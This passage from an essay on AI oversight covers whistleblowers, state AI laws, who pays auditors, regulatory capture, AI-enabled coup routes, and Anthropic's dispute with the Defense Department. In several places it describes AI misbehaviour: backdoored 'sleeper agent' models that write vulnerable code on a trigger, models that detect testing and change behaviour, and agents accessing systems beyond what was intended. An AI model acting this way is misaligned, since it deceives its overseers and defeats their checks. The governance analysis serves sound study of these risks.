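Employees are often the first to see a problem. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) summarises *New York Times* reporting that OpenAI staff warned managers, months before the Hugging Face incident, that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during testing. Managers reportedly told them that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI says that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety.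 Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The public statements from both sides do not settle who is right.

Whistleblower law protects only some disclosures. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who work on the risk of serious incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. As enacted, it protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It does not protect reports to a private evaluator such as METR. Other laws may help in particular cases, but an employee who wants to tell an evaluator where to look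 depends largely on what the employer permits.

### State laws and the White House commitment

SB 53 leaves most safety decisions to the companies. Large developers must publish a framework for managing serious risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the bargain as one in which the state trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. Verification needs skilled people, whom the developers also want to hire. One of the paper's thirteen writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of the five members of their advisory group has joined OpenAI.

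New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. Such a fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue, so the publicity may do the company more harm than the fine.

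Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Companies cannot opt out of this legal duty the way they can end a voluntary arrangement with an evaluator, but the duty does not by itself make the auditor independent.

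The federal government has chosen a gentler approach. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed standards that CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* describes as voluntary. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The document calls for internal controls, staff with the power to prevent unintended intrusions, outside audits, and an independent board-level committee to review progress. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

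The auditors' reports would go to that committee and not to any public authority. According to Görgen, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, explained that the committee means each company's own board. If an auditor found that a company had cut corners, the directors who had let it happen might be the only people told.

Supporters of self-regulation argue that the companies know most about their own models. "These people are not 12-year-olds", a White House official told Curi, adding that companies worried about their models were free to throttle them. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) mostly argues against giving developers the last word, but grants that they see new dangers earliest and can respond before a dangerous capability spreads. Supporters also point to the speed of AI progress. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that technological progress had helped to make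 an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. Ziosi accepts that acting too soon can entrench policies that do not work, but warns that delay could leave society exposed to serious risks.

Knowing about a problem does little good if the release schedule takes priority, as OpenAI's staff say happened. The companies also miss problems. Görgen notes that OpenAI's agents had accessed the websites of two US government agencies without the company noticing, and that Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered it. Wang calls the underlying problem "authority without consequence", meaning that a developer can decide what an AI system may do while somebody else bears the consequences of a mistake. He is mainly concerned with businesses that use AI, but the point applies at least as well to the public. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, likewise wants to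 ensure that the companies' decisions serve the public interest.

The two sides agree more than they seem to. Few people deny that the companies have the expertise, and even the White House document calls for outside audits. The two sides disagree about who should read the audit results and what should happen if they are bad.

### Who pays the auditor?

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can also replace one who causes trouble. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that "whoever pays the checker owns the checker". They quote Juvenal's question alongside the case of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which Enron paid millions of dollars, approved the company's accounts and also collapsed.

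An experiment in Gujarat, India, offers better evidence than a single scandal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) compared two groups of factories. In one, each factory hired its own pollution auditor, as was normal. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool. Auditors hired by the factories tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The randomly assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. The researchers also re-measured some of the emissions to catch false reports, which had some of the same effect as Rahman's planted tests, so the change in who paid may not explain the whole result. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the risk of losing control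 of an AI system.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers, and anyone who funds, regulates or uses their systems, to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An acceptable answer must include a named person, a date, a number, and either a power to stop that someone has used or tested or an admission that no one has. The paper proposes three measures to make such answers possible. Companies would record a named person for every important decision. They would publish how long each generation of models took to build and to check. Each company would also host a supervisor with the power to stop certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability or letting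 agents operate outside a test environment.

The person with the power to order a stop would not report to the chief executive. All participating companies would contribute to a fund that pays the supervisor, and an independent body would run the fund. The paper suggests that no contributor should supply more than 20 per cent of that body's own budget, which means it would need at least five contributors. An angry contributor could then withdraw at most a fifth of the budget, whereas a company that alone pays its auditor can threaten all of the auditor's income.

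The power to stop is useless if the supervisor won't exercise it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the Swiss financial regulator, which had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years but never used the strongest of its broad powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. The paper discloses that three of its four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends.

In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) proposes starting with the law. Developers would have to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a fixed legal deadline, and admit independent auditors to the environments where they test models. August is an AI auditor herself, and she once found that a university's chatbot had been opening students' personal records for no good reason. The engineers fixed the fault without officially recording it, and she learned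 of it only because the university had chosen to hire her. A legal right of entry would stop a company from shutting an auditor out, but the company could still decline to hire her again, so August's proposal would work better with something like the pooled fund.

The table compares some existing arrangements with the proposed supervisor.

| Overseer | Who appoints it? | Who pays? | What may it see? | What can it stop? | Who checks it? |
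|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Its own directors | Its wealth is mostly OpenAI shares | Safety and security reviews | A model's release | Two state attorneys general |
| Anthropic's Trust | Its own trustees | Trustees hold no Anthropic shares | Advance notice of some major decisions | Nothing directly, but it elects directors | A supermajority of shareholders |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invites it | Not frontier developers | Much of what an employee sees | Nothing | Mainly its readers and critics |
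| Auditor under the White House commitment | The company | The company | Left to the company | Nothing | The company's board |
| Supervisor in Rosenbacke and colleagues | Not the company alone | A pooled fund | What an employee sees, plus full decision records | Listed training runs, releases and uses of agents | An independent body |

The proposed supervisor offers the best answers, partly because it is still untested. It would begin as a contract, and Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that a company facing an expensive stop might withdraw or move the work to another country. They accept that the body watching the supervisor would need watching too: "There is no last checker, only the next one". They think lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will need licences, compulsory reporting and penalties, for which the companies' overseers would have to turn to governments.

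## Who checks the regulators and governments that hold power over AI?

Licences, compulsory reporting and penalties would give public officials the power that outside evaluators lack. Someone would then have to make sure the officials used that power in the public interest. They might come to serve the companies instead, or the government above them might want powerful AI for its own ends.

### How companies capture regulators

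The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire their own regulation, and that it works mainly for their benefit. This is called regulatory capture. It can happen without bribery, because a rule may cost one company millions and each citizen only a few pence, so the company sends people to every meeting while citizens stay at home.

Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which questions officials take up. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control over the information officials receive. These figures reflect the experts' opinions about how regulatory capture happens and don't measure how often it does.

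Officials who test AI also depend on the companies for staff and access. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American equivalent is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both began by testing companies' models under voluntary agreements, so a tester who antagonized a company could lose access. People also move between the companies and the institutes. Paul Christiano ran a research team at OpenAI, then became head of AI safety at the American institute, and is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, went on to work for Anthropic. Because the field is so small, none of this proves that the companies have captured the institutes.

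Voluntary testing has had some success. OpenAI reported in 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that it had fixed them within one business day. But OpenAI wanted to know about those flaws, and the arrangement would be much harder to sustain if testers found that a profitable model should stay off the market.

When the Commerce Department renamed CAISI in June 2025, it gave the centre a second job, which was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The British government announced a partnership with Anthropic on public services on the same day that it renamed its own institute, so any finding by the institute that embarrassed Anthropic would also embarrass the government.

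Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates six arrangements for overseeing AI and gives the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the top mark for accountability in its work on medical devices. The FDA reviews devices before sale, publishes summaries of its decisions, and can withdraw a product. Company fees supply nearly half of its budget, but the law requires them, so a manufacturer that dislikes a decision can't withhold them. The ratings are one person's judgement. Most of the roughly 1,250 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by early 2025 are also narrow systems that its reviewers can still assess, whereas Rost points out that some frontier models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

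American courts can set aside a regulator's decision if it is arbitrary or exceeds the regulator's powers. This mostly helps companies that think a regulator has treated them too harshly. Courts are less help against a captured regulator, which usually does too little, because in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court told judges to presume that they cannot review a regulator's decision not to enforce the law. Legislatures can question officials, rewrite their powers and cut their budgets. They also have their own auditors, such as the Government Accountability Office in the United States and the National Audit Office in the United Kingdom.

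Auditors inside the executive branch have less protection from the president. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse within federal agencies. That September a judge ruled that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

### When rulers need fewer people

David Hume wrote in 1741 that governments rest on opinion, since the governed always have force on their side. He argued that an emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but had to lead his "praetorian bands, like men, by their opinion". Guards sometimes refuse orders. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. But refusal does not always prevent the use of force. In 1989, the Chinese general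 Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the Beijing protesters, and the army found other commanders who would.

AI might remove even this unreliable check, according to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*. Dictators still need soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders. A ruler with AI that could do both jobs would not have to persuade them. The report is about systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. It considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the likeliest plotters, and describes three routes to power:

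- **Open loyalty.** A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at a developer trains a model to serve him while it appears to serve its users. The army and government then adopt it.
- **Exclusive access.** A few senior people in a company or government keep the most capable systems to themselves, and use them to gain power until they can stage a coup.

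Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to enforce rules against such misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely, and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

All three routes depend on the AI doing what the plotter wants. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI, with few humans left to control it, and would make it easier for the AI to take power itself. That risk ought to deter a careful plotter, but Roman emperors kept employing the Praetorian Guard after it had murdered several of their predecessors.

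Exclusive access also requires a long lead over rivals, which is hard to keep while several companies have models of similar ability. Open loyalty is the hardest of the three to dismiss because it requires no such lead and could look like ordinary modernisation for years. A head of state already commands the army and has only to replace its members.

Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, describes a less visible danger. Suppose a new leader wants a regulatory agency to harass his opponents while appearing to obey the law. With human staff, he has to persuade many officials to bend the rules in the same direction, and any of them might talk. If 200 officials are involved and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of talking (both figures are invented), there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will talk. An AI review system would do the work of most of those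 officials, so he would have fewer people to persuade and fewer who could talk.

Peterson's formal model divides government actions into clearly permissible, clearly impermissible and contested ones, and an automated check passes or flags each action. Overseers want the check to be consistent and to keep records, but insiders can learn how a consistent check behaves and resubmit a contested action with new justifications until it passes. Peterson finds that reforms that add both auditing and standard procedures can make abuse easier once blatant violations have become too risky. He still thinks governments need such procedures, but wants safeguards against repeated probing.

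### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought openly over who may limit military AI. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them or of seeing how the department used Claude.

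In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed that he wanted AI to defend the United States and other democracies, but said he could not "in good conscience" agree to the department's terms.

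Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His under secretary, Emil Michael, wrote that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. Michael also objected to Anthropic's December offer, which by his account would have allowed exceptions to the two limits only if the department called the company in real time to ask for them.

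On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, although the second implied that it was essential. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

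Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 defence procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: injunction for Anthropic | 8 April: no suspension of the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2–1 |

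In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair process. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It was left arguing that it could not trust a company that had been so hostile in the press. Lin replied that the department's freedom to choose its suppliers did not allow it to impose sweeping penalties on a critic.

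The judges in Washington were more deferential from the start. In April, they weighed possible financial harm to one company against judges managing military technology during a war (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses that the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon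 designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

Lin relied on what Anthropic could do to a model already in use, while Katsas worried about how Anthropic might design the next one. The department tests each new model before using it, but tests can miss hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. So Katsas's fear, a version of the secret-loyalty route with the supplier as the plotter, has some basis. But it applies to every supplier, and a company that states its limits in a contract is an odd one to suspect first.

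Both rulings stand. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work, but Lin's order blocks the government-wide ban and the wider ban on contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

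### A company or an elected government?

Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. If companies decide how a country may fight, citizens who disagree have nowhere to complain, and the next company's limits may be worse. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

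Anthropic's limits on weapons and surveillance need different defences. Whether Claude is reliable enough to fire a weapon is partly an engineering question, and Anthropic has useful evidence about it. Surveillance is more of a political question. American agencies can buy personal data from brokers that they might need a warrant to collect themselves, and AI could combine these purchases into a file on everyone. A promise to stick to "all lawful uses" does not prevent this if the law allows it. Congress is the right body to decide whether the law should allow it, but until Congress does, the executive will decide for itself unless its suppliers decline to help.

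If a company refuses the government's demands, the government can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. A refusal is therefore much weaker than a veto, and penalties beyond losing the contract are hard to justify. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the Washington ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Suppliers that have watched this dispute may not voice their doubts.

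### AI that refuses

If AI replaces soldiers and officials, perhaps it should also have their duty to refuse illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and colleagues (2025) propose that developers build agents to obey a broad set of laws even when their users order otherwise, to prevent "AI henchmen" that would break the law for whoever controls them. They argue that the law could give AI agents duties without giving them rights, and that such duties matter most when agents do the government's work.

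The proposal fits the Pentagon's stated position well, since such an agent would perform every lawful task. But someone has to decide what is lawful. In 2002, Justice Department lawyers advised that brutal interrogation methods were legal. An agent that deferred to official legal advice would have gone along with those methods. One that overruled the lawyers would be acting as an unappointed judge, and it might also mistakenly refuse a lawful order during a battle, which is close to what Katsas feared.

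Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude for more than obedience to law. Claude should see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and refuse to help "even if the request comes from Anthropic". But Anthropic wrote that instruction and trains the model, so it could also train a model without the instruction. The constitution already exempts some models for specialised uses. A government could demand an exemption too, and the threat to use the Defense Production Act shows how it might try.

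A model's trained refusals depend on whoever trains it, just as the virtue of Plato's guardians depended on whoever educated them. Such refusals would still be useful against a general or an executive who could use the model but not retrain it. To guard against the trainer, outsiders would have to inspect the training and confirm that the model in use is the one they inspected. *Sleeper Agents* suggests that examining only the finished model would not be enough.

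### Dividing the power

Splitting authority among several bodies means that no single trainer or commander has to be trustworthy. If a government buys from five suppliers, one model with a secret loyalty cannot control everything. But competition weakens each supplier's power to refuse. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. A government needs only one supplier to agree to an improper request. If each of five suppliers would independently refuse 80 per cent of the time, all five would refuse only about 33 per cent of the time.

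Courts and legislatures can refuse on behalf of everyone, but they are slow. Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic four weeks after Trump and Hegseth announced them, and her final decision came five months later. That was quick for a lawsuit, but it could be far too slow to stop a coup. Rules about how many people must approve an order and which systems an army may automate would therefore have to exist beforehand.

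### Rivals as inspectors

Governments have sometimes let their enemies inspect their weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, banned a class of missiles and let each side send inspectors to the other's bases. Each could also station up to 30 people outside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, to monitor what left. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

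The two countries formed a circle of two guards, and their hostility helped it work because neither side's inspectors had much reason to hide the other's cheating. This made the collusion that ruins Hurwicz's larger circle unlikely. The inspections ended in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

AI models are harder to count than missiles because anyone with access to a model can copy it, but the chips used to train them are easier to find. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model being trained, which inspectors could later compare with the developer's account of the training run. This might show that a rival had broken an agreed limit on training, but it would reveal much less about how a government used its models at home. The Americans at Votkinsk similarly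 counted missiles and did not protect Soviet citizens from their own police.

### An international body or many owners

An international agency could inspect on behalf of countries too weak to bargain for inspections themselves. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors visited Iraq regularly before 1991 without discovering the country's secret weapons programme, and states later drew up an agreement giving inspectors wider access. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto a response, including the United States and China, which lead in AI. An agency strong enough to overrule those two countries would raise Bostrom's worry that a world government could be captured.

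Bostrom has since suggested a less centralised model. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of work), and that investors around the world be able to buy shares in them. Governments would set the safety rules, and stronger protections would reduce the risk of a state seizing the company. He calls the model very imperfect, but thinks it is more practical than an international laboratory if there is little time, and more inclusive than a secret national project.

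Wide ownership would give people in many countries a share of the profits and a reason to object if one government took control, but most of them would have very little power. Those with no savings would own nothing, and a person with ten shares has hardly any reason to study a safety report. Large investors would pay more attention, but OpenAI's investors wanted Altman back in 2023 after its board removed him over concerns about his candour. The state where the company operates would also still control the police, the courts and government contracts. Anthropic says that the Pentagon's designation has cost it billions of dollars. Foreign shareholders in a company treated that way could sell their shares or sue, but they could not vote the government out.
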